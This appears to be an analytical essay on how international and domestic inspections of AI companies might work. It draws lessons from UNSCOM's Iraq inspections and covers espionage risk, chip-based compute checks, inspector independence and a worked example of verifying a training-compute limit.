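No international agreement provides for inspections of AI companies, but researchers have sketched what such inspections might involve. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance, three of which are inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers. Inspectors at a developer would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that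 would work up to trial inspections of data centres.

### Home inspectors and foreign inspectors

A government that sends evaluators into companies on its own territory has legal power over both, so it can order a company to let them in and prosecute an evaluator who sells what he learned there. The company may still fear that its methods will leak to competitors, or that officials will keep a copy of the model for their own use.

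An inspector from a rival state may be an intelligence officer, as some of UNSCOM's inspectors were, and his own country's courts are unlikely to punish him for the information he brings home. His government could use it to build a better military system or to attack the one he inspected. Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off therefore applies in full to inspections by a rival state. It is much weaker between the US government and an American company, because neither is preparing to fight the other.

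Domestic evaluators cannot replace international ones, however. China would have little reason to believe American officials who certified that an American laboratory had kept to a limit, and the United States would be just as sceptical of Chinese officials. Belfield suggests that each state regulate its own companies and the international agency certify the regulators. This would mean fewer foreigners in laboratories, but the agency would need a way to catch a regulator who helped a company cheat.

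### The argument for people on site

A review before release misses any model that a company keeps for itself. A company can use such a model for months to write software or run experiments, and outsiders may not know it exists. Evaluators working inside the company could test the model before staff began to rely on it, and the SAFE AI Act would have them do so.

People also notice things that nobody thought to report. UNSCOM's inspectors learned much from what Iraq had not offered them, such as the convoy at Fallujah and the pebbles in the dust at the chicken farm. In a laboratory, an engineer might similarly mention a project that appears in no document. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews because a company determined to cheat might stop its employees from contacting the authorities.

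The history of nuclear inspections gives this position some support. Baker's (2023) *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the strongest systems of nuclear verification have no known major failures, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. The SAFE AI Act's approach could have the same weakness, because an evaluator with a permanent desk in one laboratory would learn a lot about it but might learn nothing about another that the company had not declared.

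### The argument that they are too great a risk

The objection to on-site inspectors starts with the companies' own weak security. Belfield, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Companies may have improved since then, but every evaluator is another insider. A law that, like the 2025 bill, required companies to hand over weights would also put a second copy on a government network, where thieves could target it.

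An inspector who takes no files can still harm a laboratory by passing on what he remembers, which a search at the exit would not find. If he tells a rival that the laboratory tried an expensive method and abandoned it, he can save the rival months of experiments.

The risk of espionage is a much stronger argument against foreign inspectors than against domestic ones. AI companies already trust their own employees with their secrets, so a few vetted officials from the same country add only a little to the risk. But a rival state's inspectors could, with a single theft, remove whatever advantage the agreement was supposed to keep stable. Few governments would let them near the weights of their country's best models, and even a government that was following the rules could reasonably refuse.

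### The argument for remote and hardware checks

Some of the evidence can be collected from outside. Large data centres give off heat that satellites can detect, use a great deal of electricity and need chips that cross borders. Wasil and colleagues explain that accurately measuring the energy reaching a site gives a rough estimate of how much computation it performed. They also list ways to avoid detection, such as building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water or putting the data centre inside a power plant.

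Checks built into the chips could be more precise. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor would send a cryptographic challenge (a mathematical puzzle) to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip would reply in time, so a late reply would suggest that the chip was busy, perhaps with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about what it was computing.

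This is an attractive answer to the theft problem, but it still requires people. Someone has to make sure that the company has not altered the chips. Both Belfield and Baker expect inspectors to do this, although the inspectors could work in the machine room without entering the research offices. The method also measures only the amount of computation, so someone has to test the model to find out whether it will ignore instructions or help someone make a weapon.

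The best way to inspect therefore depends on the rule being enforced. For a limit on the size of training runs, chip checks and occasional visits to the hardware would expose much less confidential information than placing evaluators in the research offices. For rules about how models behave, testers need extensive access to the model, but they could work on the company's machines without taking the weights away.

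### Inspectors with another employer

Governments paid most of UNSCOM's inspectors, who went back to their old jobs after a few weeks. An AI inspector's other employer is more likely to be a company. The six companies have promised to hire auditors, who will be working for the firms they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

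A shortage of independent experts makes this hard to change. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, and researchers who stay in universities depend on companies for computing power. An official evaluator could easily be a former employee of a company he inspects, or hope to work for its competitor.

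Inspectors who work for the government face a different pressure. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of them would answer to the president's science adviser and his cyber director. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could soften its findings to please the industry, though nobody has shown that it has.

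As a safeguard, an agency could hire its own inspectors for fixed terms, pay them from a levy on every company above a certain size, and bar them from joining an inspected company or one of its competitors for a year or two after they leave. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse, which would fund and accredit evaluators, has a similar purpose.

Such rules would reduce the agency's ability to detect cheating, because some of the people best able to recognise a disguised training run would turn the job down. The agency could partly make up for this by borrowing specialists to answer narrow technical questions without showing them the rest of the evidence. UNMOVIC kept a similar exception for experts on a government payroll, which required Hans Blix's personal approval.

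### Equipment from an interested party

UNSCOM accepted American radio relays for its cameras, and according to Gellman, the relays came with hidden antennas. AI inspectors would also bring equipment, including laptops, devices to read chip logs and software to test models. A program that can read a model's answers might also be able to copy its weights, and a device that records network traffic might record more than the agreement allows.

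With hardware checks, the chip maker could be the interested party. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain. A government that relied on monitoring features built into a rival's chips would have to trust that the rival had not added other features. A laboratory could also alter the monitors to underreport its activity.

The two sides could agree on a published design and have a manufacturer make far more devices than they need. The host would choose some at random to take apart, and the inspectors would install others, also chosen at random. Since the manufacturer could not know which devices the host would open, it would run a large risk of being caught if it tampered with more than a few. The devices would stay in the laboratory after the visit so they could not carry data out.

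The drawback is that the laboratory would know what the device measured and could look for ways around it. Inspectors who found a weakness in the device would have to negotiate a new design, perhaps for months, while the laboratory exploited the weakness. UNSCOM, by contrast, could send a new instrument with its next team, because Iraq had no right to delay UNSCOM's equipment.

### Raw data in one government's hands

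From March 1998 the NSA decoded UNSCOM's intercepts and gave UNSCOM only part of the results. The equivalent in AI would be an agency that collected test results or chip logs from every company and alone decided what others could see. The American system is already somewhat like this. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force that agreed on the companies' December deadlines. Foreign customers and governments will wonder whether intelligence agencies see company data, though his role does not mean that they do.

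The temptation would be greater under an international agreement. States with the best analysts would offer to process the data, as the United States did for UNSCOM, and a small agency would find it hard to refuse.

Inspectors could instead analyse the data inside the laboratory, on machines that neither side could remove. Two groups of analysts from different countries could work on the same logs and write down their conclusions before comparing them. UNSCOM had something like this before 1998, when Britain, Israel and the United States were all decoding its recordings.

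Keeping the data in the building would make some violations harder to find, because analysts could not compare the logs with satellite pictures or intercepted messages that their governments would not send to a foreign laboratory. David Kay said that intelligence agencies gave better tips when inspectors told them what they had seen, and a strict version of this rule would stop inspectors from doing so. Keeping the logs in a store at the laboratory that neither side could open alone would help, because inspectors with a new suspicion could go back to them.

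### Searches that widen

UNSCOM's search for weapons led it, for good reason, into the offices of the services that guarded Saddam Hussein. An AI inspection could widen for similarly good reasons. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the testing centre require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. To check that humans still oversee research, an evaluator might need to read the instructions that staff give their AI systems, the results of experiments and the plans for the next model, which are the company's most valuable commercial secrets. The evaluator might also come across confidential customer data, a military contract, or evidence that the company had trained a model on material it had no right to use.

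The rules could list the questions inspectors may ask and the data needed to answer each one. If inspectors wanted more data, a judge or an agreed referee would review the disputed material in private and decide whether to grant access. Courts could also refuse to admit evidence of unrelated offences that came from an inspection, which would give companies less reason to keep inspectors away from embarrassing files.

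Butler's objection to a finite list applies here too. A company would prepare answers to the listed questions and say nothing about the rest. A few unlisted searches each year would reduce this problem, but they would bring back some of the exposure that the list was meant to prevent. If the inspector were foreign, both governments would also have to trust the referee, and few such people exist.

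### Entry rules made in a crisis

Ekéus agreed the 1996 modalities with Iraq after guards had turned his teams away, and Annan agreed the palace rules while American aircraft were waiting to attack. Neither had much time to consider how inspectors and guards would apply the wording at a site entrance.

Washington's first attempt to restrain an AI model was also improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable because of a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether the decision was wise but criticises the method. It argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise and used powers not meant for such systems, without giving the company due process.

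The SAFE AI Act could repeat the problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In a crisis during that period, the government could halt a model before it had the evaluators meant to supply the evidence, and it would have to decide on the spot what those evaluators could see.

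A better sequence would start with practice inspections at willing companies, while little is at stake. The two sides could settle how quickly a team gets in, which rooms have special rules and who hears an appeal. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers that governments can extend when they have the political will. He found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

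Rules written in calm times would have their own drawbacks. Companies would have more influence over them, and might get longer notice periods or more rooms closed to inspectors than a frightened legislature would allow. Anyone planning to cheat could also study the rules for years. A fixed review date would help, as long as the limits stayed in force if the two sides could not agree on changes.

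### An inspection of a training limit

Suppose two rival states agree that no company may use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (basic calculations) to train a model without permission. In 2024 Belfield described this figure as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. The other figures in this example are invented.

A team arrives at a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The time needed to reach the limit with every chip working on the same model is:

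10<sup>26</sup> / (100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The company says that 20,000 of the chips are idle spares and that the other 80,000 are answering customers' questions. The inspectors count the chips, check their serial numbers, and then test the claim about the spares. A company that wanted to break the limit within six months would need about 16,000 chips, four-fifths of the supposed spares. Five random challenges of the kind Shavit proposed would all miss those chips only about once in 3,000 attempts. A hidden run on 200 chips would be much harder to find, but it would take 40 years to reach the limit. The inspectors can therefore ignore small discrepancies, which was much harder for UNSCOM to do with missing shells.

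The 80,000 busy chips are a greater problem because they would all fail the challenge, whether they were answering customers or training a secret model, and the electricity bill could be similar in both cases. Wasil and colleagues think data-centre inspections will probably reveal unauthorised training only if the chips keep activity logs. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually exchange results continually, while answering a question takes a much smaller group. A log of how many chips were working together, and for how long, could show the difference without recording any customer's question.

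A company could also split a run by training a model for 20 days, saving it and continuing for another 20 days elsewhere. Each half would be under the limit, but the total would be well over it. To rule this out, the inspectors need to know what each declared run started from. The company could show them a training record of the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspectors would choose a stretch at random, repeat the training from one saved copy and check that the result was very close to the next copy. If it was, that part of the record would probably be genuine.

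| Evidence | What it would show | How it could leak | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count and serial numbers | The site's maximum capacity | Notes or memory | Report only totals and mismatches |
| Activity logs | The size and length of runs | Copied files | Analyse them inside the laboratory |
| Data, code and saved models | Whether the training record is true | Copied files; a method could leak through memory | Let a program repeat the training and show only "match" or "no match" |
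| Interviews with staff | Runs missing from the records | Memory | Limit the questions in advance |

The saved models are the most dangerous item. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte memory card. The inspectors would have to leave phones and storage devices outside, and the room could have no network connection. They would still remember how long the run took, roughly how large the model was and perhaps an unusual method. They would remember much less if a program repeated the training and no inspector opened the files. But then both sides would have to trust the program, which brings back the problem of equipment.

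The inspectors' notes would need as much protection as the files. If the notes went to the inspectors' own governments, a chip count and a sketch of the cooling system could help a rival estimate the laboratory's capacity or plan an attack on it. Iraqi officials raised a similar objection to floor plans and satellite coordinates in 1998. The notes could stay in a sealed room at the data centre, and the international agency would receive one of three findings: within the limit, over the limit or unable to tell. Coe and Vaynman's neutral inspector would report the same way.

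A finding as short as "unable to tell" would protect the laboratory but give governments too little to act on. Security Council members argued about Butler's December 1998 report even though it described individual incidents. Without such details, a government that suspected cheating would assume the worst, and one that wanted to avoid a confrontation would blame the instruments. After a disputed finding, the agency would probably have to let a few cleared officials from each side read the inspectors' notes on site, which would expose more of the laboratory's information.

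### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq, a defeated country under sanctions, and Council members could threaten to bomb it when it refused. A government has comparable power over companies on its territory, but no one has such power over the United States or China. An agreement between them would therefore contain only the access both were willing to grant. It would probably look more like the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its notice periods and negotiated access, than like UNSCOM's twelve rights. Baker also thinks that states are less willing to accept burdensome inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they currently give AI security a relatively low priority.

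States that need foreign chips are in a weaker position. Belfield would allow only countries with certified regulators to import the most advanced chips. This would reward compliance, as oil sales did for Iraq, and it could fail for the same reason, because a government that expected exporters to keep their restrictions whatever it disclosed would have little reason to admit inspectors.

Surprise would also help inspectors less at an AI laboratory than it did in Iraq. Iraq needed trucks to move its calutron magnets, and satellites could follow the trucks. A company could not remove 100,000 chips while a team waited at reception, so a day's notice would do little harm to a chip count. But even if the visit was unannounced, the company could stop a training run, delete files or send a model to another country before the inspectors had signed in. Instead of relying on surprise, inspectors would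 need records that the chips made automatically and that the company could not alter later.

Theft from an AI laboratory is also harder to detect. When Iraqi soldiers took papers from Kay's team, both sides knew which papers were missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and if the thief hides the traces, the laboratory may never know it was copied. After an unexplained leak, a government could not prove that the inspectors were responsible or rule them out.

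The most important difference is that in Iraq, the secrets that protected Saddam Hussein were mostly separate from the evidence about weapons. A roster of his guards contained nothing about missiles, so careful rules could in principle have let inspectors look for missiles without reading the roster. In the training example, the best proof that a company kept to the limit is its data, code and saved models, which are also what a spy would most like to steal. Rules about rooms and delays therefore cannot let inspectors see the evidence while keeping the secrets from them.

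Verification methods that reveal little about a model's files could separate inspection from spying. A machine would confirm a fact about the model without showing the model to anyone. Baker judges that, with such methods and other preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI training through chips would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But his conclusion covers only large-scale training on specialised chips, and in 2023 the methods still needed research. For any rule that such methods cannot check, rival governments would have to show each other their models or accept that some cheating would go unnoticed.
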